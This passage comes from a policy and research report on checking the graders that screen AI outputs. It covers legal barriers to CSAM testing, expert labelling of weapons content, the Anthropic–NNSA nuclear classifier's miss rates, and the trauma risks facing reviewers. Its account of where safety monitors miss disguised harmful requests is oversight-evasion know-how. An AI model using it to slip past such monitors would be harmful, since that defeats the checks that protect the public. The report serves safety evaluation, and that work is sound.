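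It is safer to assume that the defence does not clearly cover an audit of live outputs, in which a company samples images that real users have requested. Ministers have spoken almost entirely about testers who create images themselves, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described the plan as allowing checks on models before their release. An image from a real user is also possible evidence of that user's crime, which raises questions about reporting and preservation that section 111 does not address. A lawyer could still argue that an audit tests whether the product may be used to create CSAM, since finding a single such image that the safeguards missed proves that it can. The Act does not require testing to happen before release, and Lord Hanson spoke of "continuous" testing. Ministers could settle the point in the regulations, as long as they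 stayed within the purposes in the Act.

A test of the grader alone is even harder to fit within the permission. The grader is a classifier and does not create images, so a company that wanted to run a new version on a stored set of known misses would have to argue that it was testing the image generator, or doing something connected with such a test. This is awkward because detection still needs work. A safety protocol for developers from AISI and Thorn lists reliable detection of CSAM in model outputs among the unsolved technical problems.

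Officials also have to decide how many images a tester may make. One image is enough to show that a model *can* produce CSAM, but estimating how often a grader misses it requires a large random sample, so the tester may have to go on making illegal images long after the first. Officials who want to keep the number of new abuse images as low as possible might tell testers to stop at the first abuse image, or set a cap. If the conditions let people review only 300 of the outputs that the grader had passed, finding no CSAM among them could not show that the elusion rate was below about 1 in 100, however good the grader was.

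Neither American nor British law would cover a complete audit. American companies can read a sample of existing outputs with fairly little risk but cannot safely generate new ones. If the British regulations follow the wording of section 111, authorised testers could generate outputs and attack the model, which is where graders most need checking, but the legal basis for reading live outputs would remain uncertain.

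Companies could not easily combine the two by working across borders, because a British authorisation does not change American law. If a tester in London found an image that the grader had missed and sent it to the developer in California, the developer would be receiving CSAM. The tester could safely send a count of such misses and a description of the weakness, but the developer's engineers would have to fix the grader without seeing the images.

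### Proposals for an American safe harbour

The best-known advocate of a federal safe harbour is Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University. She argued for one in a Stanford report in 2025 and again in 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexualised images of real people, including children. She argues that fear of prosecution deters responsible developers from testing their models thoroughly, and that Congress should protect those who test in good faith.

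If Congress created a safe harbour for red teaming alone, a company could attack its own image generator, but the images would be of limited use if staff could not store them or show them to anyone. For a full elusion test, the law would also have to protect a second reader, an outside auditor and a secure test set. Those protections would have to cover images from real users as well as images from tests, and fit with the existing duty to report CSAM.

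A weaker option is a comfort letter, in which the Justice Department would state that it does not intend to prosecute a specified kind of testing. This would be much quicker than an Act of Congress, and might be enough to persuade a large company's lawyers to allow a small, well-documented test. But the letter would not change the criminal law, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also would not bind state prosecutors or stop a victim from suing.

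The Arkansas exception for adversarial testing gives testers little protection on its own, because federal law applies to images that have crossed state lines or were made with equipment that has. That covers practically any image on a commercial computer. If a tester in Arkansas stored the images in a data centre in another state, that state's law could also apply.

Two bills in Congress offer narrower protection. The PROACTIV AI Data Act would encourage developers to screen their training data for known CSAM under voluntary federal guidelines, and limit the liability of those who do. Cleaner training data may make a model less likely to produce abuse images, but the bill would not help anyone review what the model produces. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect cloud companies that store CSAM as evidence for law enforcement agencies. It shows how Congress might allow a company to hold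 illegal images for a defined purpose under strict security, but an AI developer's test set is not law enforcement evidence. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Objections to a testing defence

People who collect CSAM could claim to be testing AI models. Britain guards against this by requiring authorisation in advance, so a court can check whether a defendant had it and does not need to guess at motives. An American safe harbour that depended only on good faith would be easier to abuse, so Congress would do well to copy the British requirement or at least make testers register. A dishonest employee of an authorised organisation could still copy images for private use, but that is not testing, and the ordinary criminal law would still apply.

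A defence limited to testing does not protect large technology companies while their products go on producing abuse images, though critics may also see a safe harbour as a favour to them. Section 111 protects activities connected with a test, but gives a company no defence for releasing a model it knows to be unsafe. A test that finds a serious weakness may even make the company's position worse, since it can no longer say it was unaware of the risk.

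The complaint is stronger on competition. If the government authorises only a few organisations, charges fees and demands expensive security, large developers will find it easier to qualify than start-ups or university groups. Ministers could reply that every extra tester adds another place where illegal images might leak, which is a good reason to limit the number. Authorised charities could reduce the disadvantage by testing models for smaller developers, but someone would have to pay for the work.

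Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the UK reform but said that testing should be compulsory. Under a voluntary scheme, the developers who apply are likely to be those who already take the problem seriously. A careless company can choose not to apply, and would then have no test results to explain.

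Jones calls the defence "narrow and voluntary" and says it gives legal certainty to those who choose to test. Starting with a voluntary defence is practical, because a duty to test would make little sense while testing is a crime. Once the regulations are in force, that reason no longer applies, and the government could require developers of image generators to have their models tested. It would not need to authorise every developer if it let them use an approved outside tester.

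Compulsory testing would still miss some of the worst misuse, because offenders can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and retrain it on their own computers. AISI accepts that checks on base models before release cannot prevent this.

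## Who can judge biological, chemical and nuclear content

Most people would recognise a sexual image of a child, so the main obstacle to auditing for CSAM is legal. By contrast, a company's employees can usually read text about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons lawfully, but may not know whether it is dangerous. For example, someone without training in microbiology might not be able to tell whether an answer about growing a pathogen is good enough to help an attacker or contains a mistake that would ruin the work.

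Few people are trained to judge this content, and some of them can't see the outputs. Secrecy law restricts who may handle information about nuclear weapons. Export controls restrict who may receive some technical information in all three fields, and companies share hazardous results with only a small group.

### Accuracy, completeness and availability

An answer gives an attacker real help if it is correct, complete enough to act on and hard to find elsewhere. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 15 specialists to judge an open model's 942 answers to questions about bacterial weapons. The specialists scored each answer from 0 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and the danger of making it public.

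Answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. The researchers used 6 as their cautious threshold for concern. About 88% of the answers reached it for accuracy, 42% for completeness and 18% for danger, but only 10% reached it on all three. With a threshold of 8, the share that reached it on all three fell to 1%.

An untrained reader would probably have labelled far more than 10% of these answers harmful, since they dealt with weapons and most were accurate. Untrained readers can also miss harmful answers, because a short, dry correction to a laboratory method may look harmless and still supply the step that an attacker was missing.

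Someone still has to decide how to turn expert scores into a gold label. Ackerman and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which counted an answer as a concern if it reached the threshold either for danger or for both accuracy and completeness. Under that rule, 48% of the answers were a concern. The same scores can produce very different results under different rules, so an auditor should set the rule before the reading starts.

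To account for information that was already available, the researchers chose questions that people could not easily answer with an ordinary web search. They estimated that fully answering some of these questions might take several hours of searching. An auditor who draws a random sample of user conversations can't choose the questions in advance, and would have to search separately for each suspicious answer.

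The panel also needed several kinds of expert. It included people with doctoral-level training in microbiology or related sciences, specialists in biological weapons and biodefence, and people who knew how terrorists and states run covert operations. A microbiologist may be able to judge whether a laboratory step would work, but not whether a plan for obtaining equipment would attract attention.

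### Secrecy law and export controls

Most knowledge about biology and chemistry is not secret. The US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produced or controls, which rarely includes answers from a private company's chatbot. US rules on dangerous pathogens govern who may hold the organisms but do not stop anyone from reading about them.

Nuclear information has its own legal category, Restricted Data, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The current definition, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to decide that a particular document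 is secret.

The government has argued that this applies even to people who work out the information from public sources. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had no security clearance. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the theory was constitutional. If the theory is right, a language model could produce Restricted Data even if its training data contained no secret documents.

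To judge such an output, a company needs a cleared expert, a specialist whom the government has authorised to see classified information. Staff without clearance can't reliably tell which outputs contain it, because the detailed guides to what is classified are often classified too. The expert's label could also be classified, even though the output came from a public chatbot, because marking a weapons calculation as correct confirms that it works. The Energy Department tells cleared staff not to confirm or deny the accuracy of apparently classified material that is already public.

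Export controls in all three fields cover technical information as well as goods, including some of the know-how for producing certain pathogens, toxins, chemicals and nuclear materials. Under American rules, showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A company therefore can't assume that all its scientists are allowed to read every output, and sending outputs to an expert abroad could also count as an export.

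Export controls generally exempt published information, so they don't cover most of what a chatbot is likely to write. But the outputs that matter most are hard to find elsewhere, so they may not count as published. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, takes legal advice on export controls for this work.

### Information hazards

Companies and evaluators often choose not to share results that they could legally share, because they worry about information hazards, the risk that true information will reach people who could do harm with it. Ackerman and colleagues did not name the model they tested. It refused only about 8% of their questions, and naming it would have told attackers which model to use.

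SecureBio withholds hazardous material from its public reports. To decide what is hazardous, it checks a reference set of content that models should refuse to provide, consults people in universities, civil society and government, or does both. Developers can't make it remove unfavourable findings, and it states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise, although readers still have to trust SecureBio's judgement about what the missing material would have shown.

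| Barrier | Biology and chemistry | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Scientific training, and often knowledge of how attackers operate | Weapons knowledge that people mostly acquire in government programmes |
| Secrecy law | Rarely applies | Applies to Restricted Data, possibly whoever wrote it |
| Export controls | Apply to some unpublished technical information | Apply to some unpublished technical information |
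| Information hazards | The main reason companies restrict access | A further reason, on top of the law |

### A grader for nuclear conversations

The best-documented attempt to work around these barriers is by Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA began red teaming Claude in a top secret environment in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in such an environment. Government experts could safely judge Claude's answers there, but they were reviewing their own test conversations, not those of ordinary users.

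In 2025, Anthropic described a grader it had built with NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories to identify worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA had to keep its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so neither could share its information with the other.

After a year of red teaming, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level Anthropic could access, and Anthropic turned the list into a grader. Anthropic then used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran the grader and sent NNSA the results. NNSA compared the grader's scores with the expected labels, Anthropic refined the grader, and they repeated the process.

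Anthropic's staff could apply the list without knowing the secrets it is based on. With the list, a reader can tell whether a conversation resembles weapons work, but not whether a technical answer in it is correct.

In the reported test, the grader detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The approximate counts follow from these figures. Every error was a miss, so misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, which means that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. A test of just over 300 prompts would have looked roughly like this:

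| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flagged | 219 | 0 | 219 |
| Grader passed | 12 | 85 | 97 |
| Total | 231 | 85 | 316 |

With 12 misses among 231 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 3% to 9%. There were no false alarms among the 85 harmless prompts, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, which would produce many false alarms on a popular chatbot.

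### Why the test does not bound the elusion rate

The interval of 3% to 9% is for the miss rate. The elusion rate also depends on how common harmful conversations are, and the test prompts differed greatly from normal traffic in that respect. In the test, 12 of the 97 prompts that the grader passed were harmful, an elusion rate of about 12%. If 1 in 1,000 real conversations about nuclear topics were harmful and the grader still missed 5.2% of those, the elusion rate would be about 1 in 19,000. If 1 in 100 were harmful, it would be about 1 in 1,900.

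Nobody outside Anthropic knows which of these is closer to the truth. Even Anthropic would find it hard to estimate, because the harmful conversations it knows about are mostly those a safeguard has already caught.

The miss rate may also differ on real traffic. The interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but only if real harmful conversations resemble the artificial ones. Anthropic generated its prompts from NNSA's examples, and NNSA's red teaming had also shaped the list the grader was based on. A person who wanted help with a weapon might hide that purpose in a way that neither organisation had thought of. If the grader missed half of such conversations, the elusion rate in the first example would be about 1 in 2,000, far above the range the interval implies.

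Repeatedly refining the grader could also make the figures too favourable. A grader tends to do better on prompts that its developers have used to improve it, so the most reliable test would use prompts that nobody had looked at before.

A harmful prompt also doesn't always produce a harmful output. Claude may refuse a dangerous request, in which case the grader's failure to flag it does no direct damage. But Claude may give a dangerous answer to a question that looked like ordinary coursework. If the grader misses that answer, a test that labels prompts by what they ask for can't count the miss.

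Anthropic has since run the grader on a share of real Claude traffic, which it found "more complex and surprising" than the test prompts. The grader caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. During a crisis in the Middle East, it also wrongly flagged conversations about nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. This is evidence that the grader works to some extent outside the laboratory, but it all comes from conversations the grader flagged.

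An elusion test would need a random sample of the conversations the grader had passed, and readers with both a clearance and permission to see user data. Anthropic could seek clearances for a few employees, or remove identifying details from the sample and let NNSA read it. Neither seems impossible, but both would be slow. To bound the elusion rate at 1 in 19,000, the readers would have to read about 57,000 passed conversations without finding a miss.

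Relying on one government agency for gold labels also carries a political risk. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. A developer whose relationship with NNSA breaks down has few other sources of authoritative labels, whereas a biology company that loses a panel of experts can recruit another from universities.

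Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the nuclear grader is needed. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, she calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argues that the grader is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. A model can't leak a document it has never seen, but a capable one might combine public facts into something useful. The born-secret theory exists because people can do the same. NNSA's experts are in a good position to know whether Claude can do this, but their detailed findings are not public, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

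### How evaluators describe expert grading

For biology and chemistry, outsiders can at least ask who did the grading and how. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should publish about their tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

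When people grade a model's answers, STREAM asks the developer to report how many graders there were, their qualifications and affiliations, and how it recruited them. The developer should also describe the grading instructions and say whether the graders knew if a person or a model had written each answer. For full marks, it must state how many people independently graded each answer, how they resolved disagreements, and how closely they agreed, using a standard statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If a model graded the answers, the developer should say whether it compared those grades with human experts' grades.

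STREAM does not require developers to report how long experts spent on each answer, although McCaslin and colleagues warn that rushed graders may be superficial or inconsistent. Its only such figure is in a sample passage written to illustrate good reporting, which describes a fictional test where graders spend 8 minutes per question and disagree on 23% of the questions. Those numbers are not evidence about real experts.

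STREAM assesses only how well a developer reports benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion. Most of its questions about graders would apply equally well to an elusion test, where readers also need to know whose judgement the gold labels represent.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM. Of the 23 criteria that could be applied, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The share was lower for individual tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at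 most 5 of 19.

None of the three reports included an example question from its tests. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to reason and plan. Without an example, readers can't easily judge whether graders were qualified for the task. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

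Ackerman and colleagues are fairly open about their process by comparison. Each of their 15 specialists graded between 200 and 400 answers, so each answer received roughly three to six grades. The team discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. This changed the medians by less than 2%, but it also removed the strongest disagreements between experts. The paper reports no agreement statistic and no time per answer.

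The graders also had problems with their software. Three of them tried a new grading tool that sometimes skipped answers, and all three switched to the older one. Users of the older tool found the longer answers hard to read. An auditor who wants reliable labels from scarce experts should probably spend money on the grading software first.

### Experts in the system cards of 2026

The safety reports, or system cards, that developers published in 2026 still rely on very small groups of experts. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, two experts in defence against chemical weapons did the chemical red teaming. They found the model useful to someone working on such weapons but not capable of new insights.

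On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. Because of the first conclusion, the public version relies on safeguards that block dangerous exchanges, so it matters how much they miss.

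The second conclusion depended heavily on expert opinion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agreed with Anthropic but noted that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, one who is unusually strict or lenient can change the result, and a measure of their agreement would be very imprecise.

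These experts were judging what the model could do, not checking a grader's labels. An elusion test for weapons content would still need people with similar qualifications, and they would have to read thousands of outputs, almost all of them harmless. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 already worry that expert evaluation may become impractical as models improve, and they recommend new automated tests. An AI judge could do some of the reading, but someone would still have to check its judgments against expert labels.

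### What outside auditors are allowed to see

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, suggests three tiers of access to information: public, shared among trusted networks, and private. Trusted networks include government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. Private information stays with those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies.

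The Forum wrote these guidelines for tests of biological capabilities and calls them preliminary. Applied to an elusion test, they would probably work out as follows:

| What an outside auditor might want | Likely tier |
|---|---|
| The number and background of the expert readers | Public |
| The overall result and its limitations | Public, unless the result is too sensitive |
| A full description of the threats that the grader should catch | Trusted networks |
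| The detailed method and analysis | Trusted networks |
| The outputs that the grader missed | Private |

A missed output is a specific weakness that an attacker could exploit, which is a good reason to keep it private. An evaluator working with the developer may still see it if it bears on the evaluator's decisions. An academic who wants to check the gold labels afterwards probably can't see it, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness or a set period has passed. The Forum suggests 12 months as an example of such a period.

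Evaluators also keep information from developers. SecureBio withholds some of its test questions entirely, and for its other private tests it does not give companies the solutions or scoring details. This prevents a company from tuning its model to the test, but it also prevents the company from using SecureBio's answers as gold labels for its own grader, even when the two have worked together on the same model.

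A more serious problem is that the tiers depend on the test results. The Forum notes that researchers who find a model has crossed a danger threshold may keep most of the details private, while some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. Both positions make sense on security grounds, but together they would give the public detailed accounts of reassuring tests and only brief summaries of alarming ones. A reader comparing published audits could easily conclude that graders perform better than they do.

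STREAM offers a partial solution by letting a developer leave sensitive details out of its report if it gives them to an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that organisation's statement about what it saw. This would suit an elusion test well, because the organisation could read some of the passed outputs and confirm their labels without publishing the outputs. Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess for several other risks, but the reviewers found no sign that any third party had checked Anthropic's conclusions on chemical and biological weapons.

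## What reading harmful material does to reviewers

Reading a harmful output can harm an auditor, even one who is legally allowed to read it and trained to judge it. People whose work exposes them to the suffering of others can develop secondary trauma, with symptoms such as intrusive images, poor sleep and constant watchfulness. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) point out in *I've Seen Enough* that, under the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, repeatedly seeing such material on a screen can count as a cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) only if the exposure is part of a person's job.

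Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who decide whether online posts break a platform's rules, and from police who investigate online child abuse. In most studies of these workers, between a fifth and a third report serious distress or trauma symptoms. It is much less certain how much of this the material itself causes, or whether reading a random sample of a chatbot's outputs carries a similar risk.

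### Surveys of content moderators

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) is one of the more reliable surveys. It covered 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry, a response rate of 80%. Spence and DeMarco measured distress with the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire about the past week, scored out of 40.

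Of the moderators who answered, 39 (24.4%) had moderate to severe distress. Another quarter were in the healthy range, and the rest had low or mild distress. On a separate wellbeing scale, which asks about positive feelings and how well people are functioning, 28.8% scored low. About 40 moderators didn't answer, so the rate of moderate to severe distress across the whole company could be anywhere from about 20%, if none of them had that level of distress, to about 40%, if all of them did.

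Just under 29% of the moderators said they came across distressing content every day. They scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who came across it weekly or monthly, and nearly 9 points higher on a scale of secondary trauma that runs from 17 to 85. Spence and DeMarco found no significant link between exposure and wellbeing.

The study describes this as a dose–response effect, meaning that more exposure goes with more harm. But moderators with weekly or monthly exposure differed from those with less by only about 0.2 points on either scale. The extra distress seems to go with daily exposure rather than rising steadily with frequency. If so, someone who reads outputs for a few days each quarter may run a much smaller risk than someone who reads them every day, though the study did not test this.

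The study repeated two earlier ones that used anonymous online surveys. One of them, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2024), recruited moderators through professional networks and social media. Of the 188 who completed the CORE-10, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress. Here too, daily exposure was associated with more distress and secondary trauma but not with lower wellbeing. The other study and the company survey both found more distress among moderators who coped by trying to avoid the problem.

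The agreement between the results is encouraging because the samples were so different. Most of the earlier respondents were women and the largest group lived in Europe, while most of the company's moderators were men in Asia. The rate of distress may be higher in the online survey partly because people whose work has upset them have more reason to respond.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) says the online survey found moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of moderators. The correct figure is 34.6%. The original paper puts 6.9% of moderators in the healthy range, so the 93.1% probably includes everyone else, even people with only low or mild distress.

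In the online survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whether moderators had supportive colleagues, got feedback about the value of their work and felt bad about taking breaks. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues conclude that a good working environment protects people. That may be true, but distress could also make people feel less supported, and the researchers themselves suggest that trouble taking breaks may be a symptom of distress rather than a cause.

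### Moderators in Africa

Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the highest rates of distress in *Beyond Content Exposure*, a survey of 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. Of these moderators, 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. Their average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the average of 10.7 at the company that Spence and DeMarco studied.

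More frequent exposure was again associated with more distress. The researchers asked about frequency on a seven-step scale, and each step up was associated with about 0.9 more points of distress. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 5 points, roughly half of the 11-point gap between the two groups of moderators, so something besides exposure must account for the rest.

Working conditions are a likely explanation. In interviews, moderators described job advertisements that hid what the work involved, low pay, confidentiality agreements that stopped them from talking about the work, and employers who let their work permits expire. The way the study recruited participants may also have raised the rates. The team found participants through online groups for moderators and recruited no one still working for Meta, so every Meta moderator in the sample had left the job.

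| Survey | Who answered | At least moderate to severe distress | Link between exposure and distress | Link between exposure and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spence, Bifulco and colleagues | 188 volunteers, recruited online | 34.6% | Yes, until the analysis included working conditions | Not significant |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | 24.4% | Yes, for daily exposure | Not significant |
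| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 current and former moderators in Africa | 55% | Yes | Not significant |

It is hard to say how far any of these groups is from normal. Spence and DeMarco put the average CORE-10 score in the general population at 4.7, while Abdelkadir and colleagues put it at 9.9. The moderators at the entertainment company are far more distressed than most people by the first figure, but close to average by the second. The field is young, and *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies and little agreement about what they should measure.

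### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

Gauthier and colleagues gave 19 American moderators both a PTSD questionnaire and an interview with a trained clinical assessor. Five of the 19 (26%) scored above the questionnaire's threshold for probable PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one (5%). With so few people, the true rate of PTSD could be anywhere from almost zero to about 26%, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that everyone who scores above the threshold has PTSD.

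The study also had a comparison group of 26 people who did technical support or labelled ordinary data. On the questionnaires, the two groups did not differ significantly in PTSD or depression. About 42% of the moderators scored above the threshold for depression, but so did 31% of the comparison group. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily have attributed all of the moderators' depression to the content.

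The interviews did identify a current mood disorder in three moderators, compared with nobody in the other group. They also showed more PTSD symptoms among moderators, although the moderators' average was only about 5 on an 80-point scale. Three months later, moderators still had more PTSD symptoms, but the groups no longer differed significantly in depression or mood disorders.

Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, mostly in Asia. The number of hours a day spent on distressing content did not significantly predict PTSD or depression in either group. However, most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such material, perhaps because employers limited it, so the study could not show what longer hours would do. Negative thoughts about oneself and the future were a much stronger predictor, but such thoughts are also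 a common feature of depression, so that link is unsurprising. Microsoft funded the research and, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis.

### Cause and effect

Most of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning they measure each person only once. They can show that distress and exposure go together, but not which came first. The online survey, for example, asked moderators how often they saw something that the average person might find upsetting. Someone who is already anxious or depressed may well count more items as upsetting, and that alone would produce a link between exposure and distress.

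These surveys also miss most of the people who have left. If the moderators who suffer most tend to quit, a survey of current staff will make the job look safer than it is. Abdelkadir and colleagues found some evidence of this among TikTok moderators, with 47% of former moderators having at least moderate to severe distress, compared with 32% of current ones. Unemployment may explain part of the difference, because former moderators who had found other work were considerably less distressed than those who had not.

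None of these researchers assessed people before they started the job, either. In Gauthier and colleagues' American sample, 58% of the moderators had suffered from major depression at some point in their lives, about twice the share in the comparison group. Moderation may have caused some of those episodes, or people with a history of depression may be more likely to end up in the job.

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who developed PTSD after five years as a content moderator. She had seen images of sexual assault and child abuse, and her symptoms included intrusive images of that material and intense fear for her son's safety. The timing and content of her symptoms suggest that the work caused them. A single case shows that serious harm can happen, but it can't show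 how common it is.

### Following moderators over time

Following the same people for months or years can answer some of these questions. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, analysed surveys of 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, over 18 months. The researchers all worked for TaskUs, which had also designed the resilience training they were evaluating.

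Savio and colleagues found no significant change in secondary traumatic stress. The average score, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 21.1 in the first three months of the job, 21.5 after about eight months and 21.2 after about fourteen. Burnout rose by around one point, while resilience and satisfaction with helping others fell slightly. The researchers see the stable stress scores as a sign that the training may protect people.

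The study had no control group, so the training may have worked or there may have been little harm to prevent. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological resilience, which makes its moderators less typical. The first survey took place up to three months into the job, too late to detect any harm from the first weeks.

Only 131 of the 311 moderators took part in the last round. The others had left, had joined too late or did not respond, and the researchers could not tell which. The published averages imply that the 180 missing people started with slightly more traumatic stress than those who remained (about 21.8 compared with 20.2). The difference is small, but it is consistent with more stressed moderators being more likely to drop out. Although the surveys covered 18 months, nobody in the last group had been in the job for more than 16 months, so the study does not show how doing this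 work for five years affects someone.

### Police who investigate online abuse

Police officers have done similar work for longer and often with worse material. *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse* (Lundmark, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies from 2008 to 2024. Most officers were not severely affected, but roughly 20% to 30% had high levels of symptoms. In one set of interviews, 30 of 32 investigators said the work had not substantially harmed their wellbeing and that they would recommend it to others.

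The evidence in the review is mixed on whether more exposure harms wellbeing. Some studies found that officers who saw more material, or saw it more often, were worse off, while others found no consistent relationship. Many officers reported less stress as they got used to the work, which could be a healthy adjustment or an emotional detachment that does damage later.

The type of material seemed to matter as well as the amount. Officers found video with sound more distressing than still pictures, and had particular trouble with violence, abuse of infants and abuse by parents. This suggests that reading text may be easier than watching video, though the review did not compare the two. Many officers also said that successful investigations, which can rescue a child, helped them cope. An auditor may lack that source of support.

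The police studies have much the same weaknesses as the moderator surveys. Nearly all are one-off surveys or interviews, and several draw on the same groups of officers, so the 33 papers provide fewer than 33 independent results.

### The case that red teaming is worse

Red teamers see some of the same material as moderators, but they also help make it. Pendse and colleagues argue this puts them at additional risk. A red teamer who wants to know whether a model will write racist propaganda may have to think and write like a white supremacist, push the model until it complies, record the result and start again. The researchers call this "interactional labor" and suggest it can cause moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame about taking part in something that violates one's values.

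Some evidence for the argument comes from other activities. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers have high rates of depression and anxiety. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman they knew was not real.

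The first two comparisons are weak, because a red teamer doesn't kill anyone. The virtual-reality experiment is more relevant, because it shows that people can react to harming a character they know is artificial. But it measured stress during a short session, not lasting illness, and participants reacted less strongly when they communicated with the character only through text, as most red teamers do with a chatbot.

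The direct evidence is limited. Pendse and colleagues report that red teamers interviewed for *AURA* (2024) described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and other symptoms of PTSD. Two people who had tested AI systems wrote in the *Boston Globe* that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". However, Pendse and colleagues also note that participants in an early Anthropic red-teaming study felt positive about the task. Microsoft's red team acknowledges in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that its members may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing content. This evidence doesn't show how common the harm is, or whether red teamers are worse off than moderators.

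Much of this writing also comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote *When Testing AI Tests Us*, *AURA* and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, a 2024 essay by Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues that compares red teaming with the early days of content moderation. The essay points out that employees on a company's red team usually have secure jobs but may not be free to refuse an assignment. Pendse and colleagues' argument is plausible, and a careful employer should act on it, but so far it is a hypothesis supported by a few interviews.

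### Reading a random sample

If the findings about daily exposure hold for AI work, reading outputs for an elusion test should be safer than moderation or red teaming. Nearly everything in a random sample of passed outputs is harmless, whereas moderators mostly read posts that a user or a machine has already flagged. The argument about moral injury does not apply, because the reader, unlike a red teamer, did not prompt the model to produce harmful material.

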